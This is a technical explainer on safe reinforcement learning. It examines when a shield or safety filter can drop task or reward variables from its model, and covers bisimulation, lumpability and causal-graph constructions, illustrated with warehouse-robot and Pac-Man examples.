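# When safety-relevant state cannot be cleanly separated from task-relevant state

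## What is a safety monitor, and what does it ignore?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. When the agent drives a robot or a vehicle, the actions it tries while exploring can damage the machine or hurt someone. Engineers therefore often put a safety monitor between the agent and the machine to check whether the agent's next action is acceptable. The designer usually builds the monitor around the few variables that seem to affect safety, and leaves out those that seem to matter only for the agent's job, such as which customer a parcel is for. Leaving these out is often harmless, but sometimes a variable that belongs to the job also affects safety. A description of the job and a list of forbidden outcomes are not enough to tell whether a variable can be safely left out.

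### States, actions and hazards

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns a number to each step. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Learning means searching for a policy with a high expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones.

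"State" has a stricter meaning here than in everyday speech. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of safety methods for autonomous robots, defines it as a collection of variables that suffices to characterise a system and predict its behaviour over time. If a designer removes a variable that the system's future depends on, the remaining variables are no longer a state in this sense, because two situations can match on all of them and still develop differently.

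A hazard is a state or event that the safety requirement forbids. Some requirements are simple limits. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a water tank whose level should never fall below one litre. Other requirements concern order and timing, such as a rule that a valve, once open, stays open for at least three seconds.

A system can be unsafe before it reaches a hazard. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has not hit anything but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before the edge. A monitor that only compared the present state with a list of hazards would react too late, so it also needs a model of how the system changes over time. In another example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a 100-litre tank fills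 at up to two litres a second, and the valve must stay open for three seconds once opened. The monitor blocks any attempt to open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, although a level of 94 litres breaks no rule.

### One step of operation

A shield is a safety monitor that blocks or replaces actions. Its designer computes it from a model so that it carries a guarantee. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, describe how a shield works at each step. The agent observes the current state and proposes an action. If the shield allows that action in that state, the machine carries it out; if not, the shield substitutes one that it allows. The system then moves to a new state, the agent receives its reward, and the cycle repeats. In a common variant, the shield removes the unsafe actions first and the agent chooses from the rest.

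How does an action get onto the allowed list? Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, which presents a software library for building shields, give each action a in each state s a risk:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to s′, and p(s′) is the lowest probability of a later hazard that any policy could achieve from s′. The shield allows the action if its risk is at or below a threshold that the user sets. In the library's sample code, the threshold is 5% and the hazard is any unsafe state within fifteen steps. If every action exceeds the threshold, the version of the shield that acts before the agent chooses offers it only the least risky ones. The version that acts after the agent chooses needs a rule for replacing the action, and a simple option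 is to always substitute a fixed action such as braking.

The formula leaves out reward but uses transition probabilities from the designer's model, so the guarantee is only as good as that model. Heck and colleagues accordingly describe a shielded agent's decisions as safe "within the assumed model". They also show that testing actions one at a time can fail even when the model is perfect. Two actions may each pass a local test while a policy that takes both exceeds the overall limit on risk, and common probabilistic shields do not prevent this.

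Control engineers use a close relative of the shield called a safety filter, which switches to a backup policy when a proposed action looks unsafe. Hsu and colleagues describe it as a monitor, an intervention scheme and a fallback strategy that informs both. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three designs, of which model predictive shielding is the easiest to follow. At each update, the filter simulates the agent's own policy for one short interval and the backup policy after that. If the simulated path avoids every hazard and ends somewhere the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely, the agent stays in control. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

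Such a filter will sometimes stop an agent that would have been fine, because it tests whether the backup could rescue the situation, not whether the agent would have got into trouble. A monitor that refuses safe actions is called conservative. Conservatism reduces performance, and a monitor that makes too few distinctions between states can easily be conservative.

### What the monitor leaves out

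An abstraction maps each full state to one of the fewer states that the monitor distinguishes. The simplest kind deletes variables. In Pranger and Könighofer's library, the user writes a translation function that keeps only the features of the agent's observation that the shield's model contains.

A fibre is the set of full states that an abstraction maps to the same abstract state. The monitor cannot distinguish between these states, so it gives the same verdict on an action in all of them. This does no harm if the action is safe in all of them or hazardous in all of them. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), which studies filters that read a learned encoding instead of hand-picked variables, calls a fibre contaminated when the same action is safe in one of its states and hazardous in another. The monitor must then either let the hazard through or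 refuse the safe case along with the dangerous one.

Designers who delete variables usually rely on one assumption: *the monitor's state can omit any variable that affects only reward.*

The shielding literature assumes, more or less openly, that a safety monitor can ignore whatever doesn't affect safety. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, write that for safety "the reward structure can be neglected". Pranger and Könighofer tell the user to keep only the features relevant to the safety requirement. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield for a version of Pac-Man that tracks the player and the ghost and ignores the coins. That choice looks right, since coins affect the score but not where the ghost can go. Their method requires the designer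 to know the "safety dynamics", a reduced MDP that still contains all the safety-relevant information. They call this a strong assumption and say that most shielding methods share it.

Ignoring the agent's objectives is much safer than ignoring the state variables those objectives mention. Hsu and colleagues prove that a designer can in principle build an ideal safety filter without knowing the agent's objectives. They compare this to a separation principle, since one team can write the task policy while another writes the filter. But the filter in their proof reads the full state, including every variable that the agent's objective mentions, so their result does not justify deleting those variables.

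### The warehouse robot

A small example makes the assumption concrete. A warehouse robot carries parcels across a platform that ends in a ledge. Three variables describe its situation:

- the distance to the ledge;
- the load, which is either empty or a parcel;
- the delivery target, which is the place where the current parcel should go.

At each step the robot can drive on or brake. The hazard is going over the ledge. The robot earns reward by picking up parcels and bringing them to the right target, so reward depends on load and target, but the definition of the hazard includes neither. The designer therefore drops both and builds a shield that tracks only distance from the ledge. Each fibre of this abstraction contains every situation in which the robot is at a given distance, with or without a parcel and whatever its target. The shield permits driving on in all of these situations or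 in none of them.

This example is a simplified variant of a case that Jansen and colleagues ran. In their simulated warehouse, fork-lifts fetch packages from shelves and bring them to an exit, and a collision ends the run. The learning agent sees whether its vehicle has a load, how far away the next package and the exit are, and whether another vehicle is near. The shield's model contains the vehicles' positions and whose turn it is to move, but not their loads. A fork-lift in that model moves the same way whether or not it is carrying anything, so the model can safely leave out the vehicle's own load.

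The warehouse benchmark in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has different dynamics. Its simulator keeps one map of the cells that robots occupy and another of the cells that shelves occupy. A robot carrying a shelf takes up space on both maps, so picking up a shelf changes what the robot can collide with. The job is nearly the same as in Jansen and colleagues' warehouse, and the reward depends on carrying things in both. Whether load belongs in a collision monitor therefore depends on each simulator's dynamics.

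### Three claims about a dropped variable

"It affects only reward" can mean three things, and a designer who has checked one of them may believe that the others follow.

The weakest claim is that the variable does not appear in the definition of the hazard, which anyone can check by reading the safety requirement. The claim holds for both load and target, because a fall from the ledge is a fall whatever the robot is carrying and wherever it was going. But the definition describes the bad outcome and leaves out what leads to it, so a monitor may need a variable that the definition omits. In the example of the car and the cliff, the requirement concerns only the car's position, but nobody would build a monitor that ignored its speed.

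A stronger claim is that the variable does not influence the hazard's dynamics. Given the variables the monitor keeps and the actions that follow, the probability of any future hazard should not depend on the value of the dropped variable. Bisimulation is one exact version of this condition. To check it, the designer needs to know something about motors, floors and brakes, because the requirement alone does not contain enough information. The target very probably meets the condition, since an address in a job queue does not affect the wheels. Load may not, because a parcel adds weight, which can change how far a robot rolls after it brakes.

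State can also affect safety indirectly, including through the behavior of other vehicles. Jansen and colleagues predict the behavior of each of the other fork-lifts from its position and the rough relative position of the agent's vehicle, but not from whether it is carrying a package. A loaded fork-lift presumably has more reason to head for the exit than an empty one, so the other vehicles' loads might well help to predict a collision even though the agent's own load does not.

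The last claim is that the variable does not influence the agent's choices. This is nearly always false for a reward variable, and it should be, because a robot that ignored its target would deliver nothing. For most shields, it is harmless that the claim is false. Heck and colleagues define a shield without reference to the agent's policy, and the risk formula above assumes that the safest possible behaviour follows the action being evaluated. The verdict on driving on at a given distance is therefore the same whether the robot is heading for the near door or the far one.

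Choices do affect how often accidents happen. Jansen and colleagues concede that a series of bad choices can lead to a violation with high probability even though their shield checks each one. If the way to one target runs along the ledge, robots with that target will spend more time near the edge, and more of them will fall if the shield tolerates a little risk at each step. Accidents will then cluster by target, but the shield doesn't need to know the target if the target only affects how often the robot comes near the ledge, not what happens when it brakes there.

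For some monitors, the agent's choices do matter. Gatekeeper, one of the filters that Kim and colleagues review, simulates the agent's own policy to find the longest time it can run before the backup has to take over. If the simulation lacked the target, the simulated robot could go down the wrong aisle, and gatekeeper could certify a path that the real robot will not take. So the designer has to know how a monitor evaluates safety before deciding what information it can ignore.

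Jong and Stone asked a similar question about learning in general: "When should we ignore a feature?" Earlier work had answered that a feature is safe to ignore if states that differ only in that feature share the same one-step model. Their alternative, policy irrelevance, is a condition on the agent's choices rather than on the dynamics, and allows a feature to be ignored if the agent can act optimally without it. This is sensible for a learner that only maximizes reward, but it doesn't help a designer of shields, because danger may depend on a variable that doesn't affect which actions earn the most reward.

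The assumption needs the claim about dynamics, but the usual wording doesn't make this clear, because "relevant to the safety requirement" could describe a variable that the requirement mentions or one that changes the chance of violating it. Alshiekh and colleagues set a stricter condition, which is that the abstraction must allow for everything the real system can do. Their method would therefore accept a model that leaves out the robot's load, provided the model allowed for how a loaded robot brakes. If the real system does something the model rules out, their construction counts the episode as a win for the shield, because a shield only has to work in environments that fit its abstraction. A shield computed for empty robots could thus be correct by this standard even if a loaded robot rolls over the ledge.

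## Why leave reward variables out?

To compute a shield, a program has to assess every action in every state of the designer's model, so whether the computation is feasible depends largely on the number of states. Each yes-or-no variable that records progress on a task, such as whether a particular parcel is still on its shelf, doubles that number, and thirty of them multiply it by about a billion. Designers left such variables out mainly to keep the computation feasible. Leaving them out also lets one shield serve many tasks, because the shield stays the same when the reward changes.

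### A game against the environment

Alshiekh and colleagues adapted shields to reinforcement learning from research on reactive systems, which are programs that continually respond to inputs. Their method starts from two automata, simple machines that read a run of the system step by step. One encodes the safety specification and enters an error state when the run breaks a rule. The other, the abstraction, enters an error state when the environment does something the designer considered impossible, such as filling the water tank faster than two litres a second. The abstraction specifies what can happen but contains no probabilities.

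The method combines the automata into a game between the environment, which picks the next observation, and the system, which picks the next action. Each position in the game is a pair (q, m), where q is the state of the specification automaton and m is the state of the abstraction. The system wins if every position in the run meets this condition:

q is not an error state, or m is an error state.

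A program finds the winning positions by working backwards from the losing ones. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The program first marks the unsafe states. It then marks every state in which the environment can force the run into a marked state whatever the system does, and repeats this step until it finds no more states to mark. The shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the run among the unmarked states. The water tank game has 602 positions, and the computation took less than a second.

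Under the second half of the condition, a departure from the abstraction counts as a win for the shield. Without this rule, the environment could win by doing something impossible, such as filling the tank instantly, and no shield could exist. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all departures into a "paradise state" from which the system always wins. Every action in that state counts as winning, so a shield built this way stops blocking actions once it has observed a departure.

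In return, the amount of computation needed to build the shield depends on the specification and a very coarse model of the system. Alshiekh and colleagues stress that it doesn't depend on parts of the state that are irrelevant to enforcing the specification. In one of their grid worlds, a robot earns its reward by visiting coloured regions in a set order. The safety rules forbid it to hit a wall or stay on a bomb for more than two steps, and neither rule depends on which regions it has visited. Computing the shield took two seconds.

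The division of labour also helps when the designer doesn't understand the reward. In the water tank example, the agent should save energy, but nobody knows in advance how the heater's consumption varies with the water level. The agent can learn this by trial and error while the shield keeps the tank from overflowing or running dry, which requires knowing only the flow rates.

Alshiekh and colleagues sometimes keep a task variable in the shield. They also shielded an agent playing *Seaquest*, a video game in which a submarine has to pick up divers. One of their rules forbids the submarine from surfacing if it has enough oxygen but no divers on board, so the shield reads the number of divers.

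### Pac-Man without the dots

Jansen and colleagues extended shields to probabilistic systems and represented reward separately in the model. They begin with an arena, a graph whose nodes are positions and whose edges are possible moves. The learner controls one agent, called the avatar, but not the other agents, called adversaries.

A token function then assigns a 0 or a 1 to every edge, and the avatar earns a reward when it takes an edge whose token is active. In Pac-Man the tokens stand for the dots, and in the warehouse they stand for packages on the shelves. Jansen and colleagues also describe a taxi that earns a reward at each pick-up or drop-off point, and that point's token then switches off permanently. They write that the token structure "is not relevant" if the specification limits the probability of a collision to 0.5%.

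The shield also needs a prediction of what the adversaries will do. Jansen and colleagues watch each adversary in small arenas and divide the surroundings into zones, such as near and far or north and south. They count how often the adversary at node v takes each edge e while the avatar is in zone c, and turn the counts h into probabilities:

B(e | v, c) = h(e, c) / Σ h(e′, c)

The sum runs over all edges e′ that leave v. Because the counts don't record tokens, the model predicts the same ghost behaviour in a full maze as in a nearly empty one.

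The arena and these probabilities form what Jansen and colleagues call the safety-relevant quotient, the reduced MDP from which they compute the shield. Each state records the position of the avatar, the positions of the m adversaries and whose turn it is, so a graph with |V| nodes gives |V|^(m+1) · (m+1) states. Including the reward would also require recording whether each token is on or off, which multiplies the number of states by 2^|E| if each of the |E| edges has a token. For example, a toy maze with 20 nodes and one adversary has 800 states without tokens and about 839 million with 20 tokens.

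Jansen and colleagues estimate that, for the classic Pac-Man maze, the quotient has roughly 10^12 states and the full model 10^50. The ratio, 10^38, is about the number of combinations that 126 independent on/off tokens would produce.

Even 10^12 states are too many to analyse at once. Jansen and colleagues therefore analysed each of the avatar's decisions separately and looked only ten steps ahead, which left out everything the agents could not reach in that time. They also computed the risk from each ghost separately and combined the results. The individual models still had about a million states, and the largest maze took 269,426 analyses and about five and a half hours on a single processor thread. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used a smaller Pac-Man maze with only one ghost, and their model exceeded 100,000 states even without the coins.

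The dots in Jansen and colleagues' Pac-Man game don't affect how anything moves, so the program can calculate the risk of each arrangement of Pac-Man and ghosts once instead of repeating the calculation for every combination of dots. This wouldn't work in a version with power capsules, which let Pac-Man eat the ghosts for a while.

### What the shield achieved

Jansen and colleagues' shield compares each action with the safest one available. It allows an action if

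δ · risk(action) ≤ lowest risk of any action in that state,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, at δ = 0.5 the avatar may take up to twice the lowest risk, and at δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. The rule always leaves at least one action, but it can allow a very dangerous one when every alternative is about as bad.

In the experiments, Pac-Man gained 10 points for each dot and lost 1 point for each step. It gained 500 points for clearing the maze and lost 500 for getting caught. The table gives averages over 300 training games.

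| Maze | Games won without shield | Games won with shield | Score without shield | Score with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

The shield improved the score in every maze, but it rarely led to a win against three ghosts and never did against four. Jansen and colleagues explain that a shield that looks ten steps ahead cannot keep several ghosts from encircling Pac-Man. The shield still kept him alive longer. A score of 340 after a 500-point penalty means he collected more than 84 dots in an average game before a ghost caught him.

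These failures came from the short horizon, not from leaving the dots out of the model. If anything, adding the dots would have left less computing power for looking ahead. The comparison makes the shield look somewhat better than it is, because the learner was weak. Its only inputs were the distance to the nearest dot and two warnings about nearby ghosts, and Jansen and colleagues describe the resulting policies as basic reflex controllers.

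In the warehouse, the most dangerous area is near the exit, where all the forklifts bring their packages. Jansen and colleagues therefore shielded only the crossings closest to the exit. Without a shield, the avatar delivered all its packages in 16% of runs, with an average score of −186. Shielding two crossings raised the success rate to 31%, and shielding eight raised it to 71%, with an average score of 420. Shielding more than eight made little further difference.

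Reward did affect the Pac-Man shield in one way. Jansen and colleagues used an option called iterative weakening, which lowers δ when the avatar stops making progress on its task and restores it when progress resumes. The risk of each action is still independent of the dots, but how much risk the shield tolerates depends on the avatar's progress. Jansen and colleagues concede that a series of bad choices can add up to a violation, and this weakness would remain even if the model contained every dot.

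### Tracking only the dangerous objects in an image

Many shields read their variables directly from a simulator, but a real robot has to extract them from sensor data. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) built a monitor that works from images. They left reward variables out for a different reason. A monitor needs a detector for any object it tracks, and training a detector takes labelled examples. Hunt and colleagues argue that earlier methods with formal guarantees required the designer to describe everything relevant to reward in the same variables as the safety rules, which could mean more labelling and a new description for every task.

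Their system trains a detector only for objects that matter to safety. It needs one picture of each such object and one of the background, and generates training images by pasting the objects onto the background in different places. The learning agent receives the whole image, so it can still learn which other objects bring reward. In their simplest test, the agent collects X-shaped objects and avoids O-shaped ones. The monitor tracks the agent and the Os but not the Xs.

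Whenever the agent proposes an action, the detector locates the dangerous objects and the monitor checks the action against a rule. If the action fails, the system picks one at random from the actions that pass. Hunt and colleagues prove the rules beforehand with a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs. For a robot moving in a straight line towards an obstacle, the rule is:

2B(d − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv)

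Here d is the distance to the obstacle, v is the robot's speed, a is the proposed acceleration, T is the longest time until the next decision, B is the braking rate and ε is an allowance for detection errors. The inequality holds if the robot can accelerate at a for the whole time T, then brake at B, and still stop before it reaches the obstacle.

Their safety theorem states that every state the system visits is safe, provided that four assumptions hold:

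- The detector places every relevant object within a distance ε of its true position, and the designer knows an upper bound on the number of objects.
- The system starts in a safe state, and at least one safe action is always available after a series of safe actions.
- The model of the environment is "correct up to simulation", which means that the outcomes it predicts from the detected positions always include what really happens next.
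- The model of the agent's own behaviour is correct in the same sense.

Hunt and colleagues consider these assumptions mild. The first is hard to meet with a real camera, because when a detector misses an object, its error is not small and bounded. The third determines whether the monitor can leave a variable out. It lets the model ignore the Xs only if the predicted outcomes cover what happens with any arrangement of Xs. In the braking rule, B is a fixed number, so the third assumption fails if a variable outside the model can make the brakes weaker than B.

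The assumptions appear to hold in the simulations. Hunt and colleagues tested the same learning algorithm with and without their monitor in four environments. The unmonitored agent took between 3,733 and 13,983 unsafe actions during training, depending on the environment, and the monitored one took none. The monitor reduced reward very little. Both agents scored 10.5 in the test with Xs and Os, and in a simulation of one car following another, the monitored agent scored 967 against the unmonitored agent's 529.

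It can be useful for a monitor to ignore reward. In one environment, the agent earns points for cleaning up messes, and hitting an obstacle removes it and scatters new messes in its place, so the agent can gain points by causing a collision and cleaning up afterwards. The monitor's rule doesn't include the messes, so no number of them can make a collision acceptable. Collisions affect the messes, but the monitor only requires that the messes not affect how the robot moves or where the obstacles are, and they don't.

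### The assumption in recent papers

Shielding papers from 2025 and 2026 still rely on the separation, usually because it keeps the model small. Könighofer and colleagues write that a designer can shrink a model by "disregarding any features irrelevant to safety". For a delivery drone, their examples of such features are temperature and the position of the goal. Neither affects whether the drone hits a building in their simulation, where it moves between cells of a grid and the wind sometimes pushes it off course. For a real drone, temperature can affect safety because cold weather weakens batteries.

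The same article shows that the safety requirement can change which variables are irrelevant. It gives "The UAV must reach the target within 30 minutes" as an example of a safety property. A shield for that property has to track the target's position, while a shield that only prevents collisions can ignore it.

Könighofer and colleagues warn that a shield cannot prevent an accident if its model fails to capture something that matters to safety. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) similarly warns that a shielded agent that cannot observe the full state may still break its safety rule if the possible transitions in its shield's model differ from those in the real system. The paper also describes a car whose reward may depend only on arriving with enough fuel, while its safety rule covers only collisions.

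Choosing which features to keep is still largely a matter of judgement. Pranger and Könighofer say that the choice depends on the problem and that deriving a suitable abstraction takes considerable expertise. Their library generates the models automatically for its own grid worlds, where the program already has a complete description of each one. For any other environment, the user has to write the model.

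*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) calls building a shield on a safety-relevant abstraction "the common approach". It allows two states to share an abstract state only if they have the same safety labels, the same available actions and the same possible probabilities of moving to each abstract state. Reward isn't part of this condition, so a designer may drop a reward variable that doesn't affect any of the three. The paper's theorems assume an abstraction with these properties.

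## When is it safe to drop a variable?

The condition in *Robust Shielding* is a form of bisimulation, which groups states so that those in the same group match in everything currently relevant and have the same probability of moving to each group next. If deleting a variable produces such a grouping, a shield computed from the remaining variables gives the same verdicts as one computed from the full state. The idea is easiest to see in systems without a choice of actions.

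### Lumping a Markov chain

A Markov chain is an MDP without actions or rewards. From each state, the system moves to the next one with fixed probabilities. Suppose an observer divides the states into groups and records only which group the chain is in at each step. *Lumpability and Commutativity of Markov Processes* (Tian and Kannan, 2006) calls this record a lumped chain and points out that it may not be a Markov chain. The probability of the next group can depend on earlier groups, because they can give information about which state within the current group the chain occupies.

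A chain is lumpable if the record is always a Markov chain and its transition probabilities don't depend on where the original chain started. Tian and Kannan quote a test for this from a textbook by Kemeny and Snell. For every pair of groups E and F, the sum

Σ p(i, k), over all states k in F

must have the same value for every state i in E. Here p(i, k) is the probability of moving from i to k. Members of E may move to different states inside F, but their total probability of entering F must be equal.

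A warehouse robot whose record omits only its load can fail this test. Suppose the robot always brakes one metre from the ledge. An empty robot always stops in time, but a loaded one slides over the edge 10% of the time. The group "one metre away" then contains states with a 0% and a 10% probability of entering the group "over the ledge". An engineer who estimates a single probability for the group will get 5% if half the robots in the trials were loaded, and 1% if a tenth were. The estimate depends on the mix of robots in the trials, and neither figure is correct for a loaded robot or an empty one.

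### Adding actions

*A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) traces bisimulation to research by Milner and Park around 1980 on programs that run at the same time and interact. Larsen and Skou's probabilistic version followed in 1991. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) applied the idea to MDPs and noted its close relation to lumpability. The main change is that the test must hold for each action separately.

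Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction*, give the usual definition, which also goes by the name model-irrelevance. Two states s₁ and s₂ may share a group only if, for every action a and every group G,

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a), and

Σ P(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ P(s′ | s₂, a), over all states s′ in G.

R is the reward. Every MDP has a bisimulation that puts each state in its own group, but it doesn't reduce the number of states. The useful bisimulation is the one with the fewest groups.

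Dean and Givan's algorithm starts from a partition that separates states with different rewards. It then looks for a group whose states have different probabilities of entering some other group under some action, and splits the first group into parts whose states have the same probability. It repeats this until no group needs splitting. Dean and Givan prove that the result is the unique coarsest bisimulation that respects the starting partition, and that an optimal policy for the reduced MDP is also optimal in the original.

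The algorithm accepts any starting partition. For a safety monitor, the designer can start by separating hazardous states from all others and leave reward out.

### Cost in place of reward

Simão, Jansen and Spaan (2021), in *AlwaysSafe*, made this substitution explicit. They work with constrained MDPs, which have a cost function C(s, a) alongside the reward and a limit on the expected total cost of an episode. They call an abstraction φ cost-model-irrelevant if φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) implies, for every action a and every abstract state z,

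- equal cost: C(s₁, a) = C(s₂, a);
- equal transitions: Σ P(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ P(s′ | s₂, a), over all states s′ in the fibre of z.

Under this definition, two states can share a fibre even if one earns a large reward and the other earns nothing. Equal cost means that the dropped variable is not part of the hazard's definition, and equal transitions mean that it does not influence the hazard's dynamics. The variable may still influence the agent's choices.

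Simão and colleagues build the abstract model by averaging the costs and transition probabilities within each fibre, using weights that add up to one. If the abstraction is cost-model-irrelevant, the weights make no difference, because the numbers being averaged are all equal. Otherwise the weights matter, as they did for the engineer who got 5% from one set of tests and 1% from another. Starre and colleagues explain that an agent that sees only the abstract state then faces a partially observable problem, and that treating it as an ordinary MDP can produce policies far from optimal.

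### Why the hazard probabilities agree

The two conditions cover only one step, but together they guarantee that the full and abstract models agree over any number of steps. The proof is by backward induction, starting with no steps remaining and adding one at a time.

Suppose every hazard state has a cost of 1 and every other state has a cost of 0. States in the same fibre must have equal cost, so hazards and safe states are in separate fibres. Let pₖ(s) be the lowest probability, over all policies, of reaching a hazard from state s within k steps. Let qₖ(z) be the same quantity for abstract state z in the abstract model. We claim that pₖ(s) = qₖ(φ(s)) for every s and k.

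With no steps remaining, both numbers are 1 if s is a hazard and 0 otherwise, so the claim holds for k = 0.

Now suppose it holds for k steps. With k + 1 steps remaining, both numbers are still 1 if s is a hazard. If it isn't, the safest policy chooses the action a that minimises

Σ P(s′ | s, a) · pₖ(s′), over all states s′.

By assumption, pₖ has the same value, qₖ(z), throughout the fibre of z. The sum can therefore be rearranged by fibre:

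Σ [probability of moving from s into the fibre of z under a] · qₖ(z), over all abstract states z.

Equal transitions make the bracketed probability the same for every state in the same fibre as s, and this probability is also the transition probability in the abstract model. The sum for each action is therefore the same in both models, and so is the minimum over actions. This proves the claim for k + 1 and, by induction, for every horizon.

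The proof also shows that each action has the same risk in both models, so a shield that compares this risk with a threshold will allow the same actions in both. The safest policy in the full model may read the dropped variable, but reading it doesn't lower the risk. The same argument works for the highest hazard probability, and for the hazard probability of any fixed policy that reads only the abstract state. It doesn't work for a fixed policy that reads the dropped variable, because that policy may choose different actions in states that share a fibre.

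### Following the arrows

A large model has too many states to check the two conditions state by state. But if the states consist of separate variables, the designer can instead check how the variables depend on each other. Designers usually represent these dependencies with a graph called a dynamic Bayesian network. An arrow runs from X to Y, making X a parent of Y, if the present value of X influences the next value of Y under at least one action.

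Simão and colleagues use the graph to find a set of variables that is sufficient for safety:

1. Start with the variables that appear in the cost function.
2. Add all their parents.
3. Add the parents of the new variables, and repeat until there is nothing left to add.

The abstraction keeps the ancestors of the cost and deletes every other variable. Simão and colleagues prove that this abstraction is always cost-model-irrelevant. *Structured Reachability Analysis for Markov Decision Processes* (Boutilier, Brafman and Geib, 2013) describes the same kind of analysis for reward, which deletes any variable with no "causal chain" to the reward variables the designer has kept.

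Two versions of the warehouse robot example show how much can depend on one arrow. In the first, all parcels weigh the same, and staff load and unload the robot at rates that don't depend on where the parcels are going. In the second, staff choose each load according to the robot's target, giving heavy crates to robots that serve the loading dock and light parcels to the others, so the load variable has to record weight. The table lists each variable's parents.

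| Variable | Parents in the first warehouse | Parents in the second warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the ledge | distance, load | distance, load |
| Load | load | load, target |
| Delivery target | load, target | load, target |

The hazard is a fall, which depends only on distance, so the construction starts with distance in both warehouses. The parents of distance are distance itself and load, so load joins the set. In the first warehouse, load has no parent except itself, so the construction stops there and the shield can drop the target. With 20 distances, two loads and 50 targets, dropping the target shrinks the model from 2,000 states to 40. The original shield tracked only distance, but it needed to track load as well.

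In the second warehouse, target is a parent of load, so it joins the set too, and the shield must keep all three variables. The target still has no direct effect on how the robot moves. Two empty robots at the same distance from the ledge are equally likely to fall on their next move, even if only one serves the loading dock. But a step later, that robot may be carrying a heavy crate. A designer who tested only whether the target changes the robot's next position would wrongly conclude that it was irrelevant.

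If every variable is an ancestor of the cost, no variable is dropped and the abstract model is identical to the full one. If the cost depends only on the action, the set of ancestors is empty and a single abstract state is enough.

The construction often keeps more than necessary because it can only keep or delete whole variables. Dean and Givan give an example with three yes-or-no variables, A, B and C. Reward depends only on A, B influences A only while A is false, and C influences only itself. Following the arrows removes C and leaves the four combinations of A and B. The coarsest bisimulation has only three groups, because B makes no difference while A is true. However, Dean and Givan prove that finding the smallest set of groups is NP-hard when logical formulas describe the groups, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

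The construction can also keep too few variables if the graph is incomplete. Simão and colleagues' proof assumes that, given the present state and the action, the variables change independently. This assumption fails in a factory that Boutilier and colleagues describe, where a machine assembles two parts into one and the same success or failure decides what happens to both. They represent this dependence with extra arrows between variables at the same time step. If a robot in the second warehouse can pick up a crate and brake within one step, the graph needs an arrow from its new load to its new distance, and the designer has to trace that arrow back as well.

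### Influence in one direction

The construction follows arrows only backwards, so it ignores any arrow from a kept variable to a dropped one. In the first warehouse, for example, the shield can drop the target even though load influences it, since each new parcel comes with a new address.

The proof shows why such arrows are harmless. Let K be the variables that the shield keeps and D the ones it drops. The probability of the next state splits into two factors:

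P(K′, D′ | K, D, a) = P(K′ | K, a) · P(D′ | K, D, a)

The first factor doesn't contain D, because every parent of a kept variable is also kept. The designer gets the probability of moving to an abstract state by summing over all possible values of D′. The second factor sums to 1, whatever influences D, so only the first factor remains.

Safety variables may therefore influence task variables in any way, but no task variable may influence a safety variable. In Jansen and colleagues' Pac-Man, positions affect the dots, but the dots don't affect how the positions change. If the ghosts sped up as the dots ran out, the shield would need to track at least the number of dots left.

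The agent's own decisions are not arrows in this graph, which describes only what happens once the robot has taken a given action.

### Why safety needs less than bisimulation

Bisimulation ensures that the abstract model neither understates nor overstates any risk. Safety alone requires only that the model never understate risk, which a one-way simulation relation can ensure. For example, a shield for the second warehouse could treat every robot as if it carried the heaviest crate and drop both the load and target variables, although it would then block some safe actions.

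Bisimulation is stricter than necessary even for a designer who wants exact hazard probabilities. Suppose one state always leads to a situation with a 10% risk, and another is equally likely to lead to a situation with a 20% risk or one with no risk. The overall risk is 10% from either state, so a shield could treat them alike, but a bisimulation separates them because they lead to different groups of states. *Equivalence Notions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Linear Control Systems* (2016) ranks bisimulation as the strongest of the usual equivalences except isomorphism, which requires the systems to have identical structure.

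*Bisimulations Meet PCTL Equivalences for Probabilistic Automata* (2011) compares bisimulation with agreement on all properties expressible in PCTL, a standard language for statements such as "the probability of a collision is at most 1%". Two states in a Markov chain agree on all these properties exactly when they are bisimilar, but in systems that also involve choices, such as MDPs, two states can agree on all of them without being bisimilar.

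Bisimulation also compares the same action in both states, so it misses some obvious symmetries. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) gives the example of walking. Moving the free leg forward requires a command to the right leg when the left is on the ground, and to the left leg when the right is on the ground. The two situations are mirror images, but grouping states alone cannot merge them because the same command does different things in each.

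A designer can check a bisimulation one step at a time. Grouping states directly by their hazard probabilities would require first calculating those probabilities in the full model, which is the computation the abstraction was supposed to avoid. However, exact equality is rare outside simulators, so later work also allows approximate bisimulations.

### What AlwaysSafe proves

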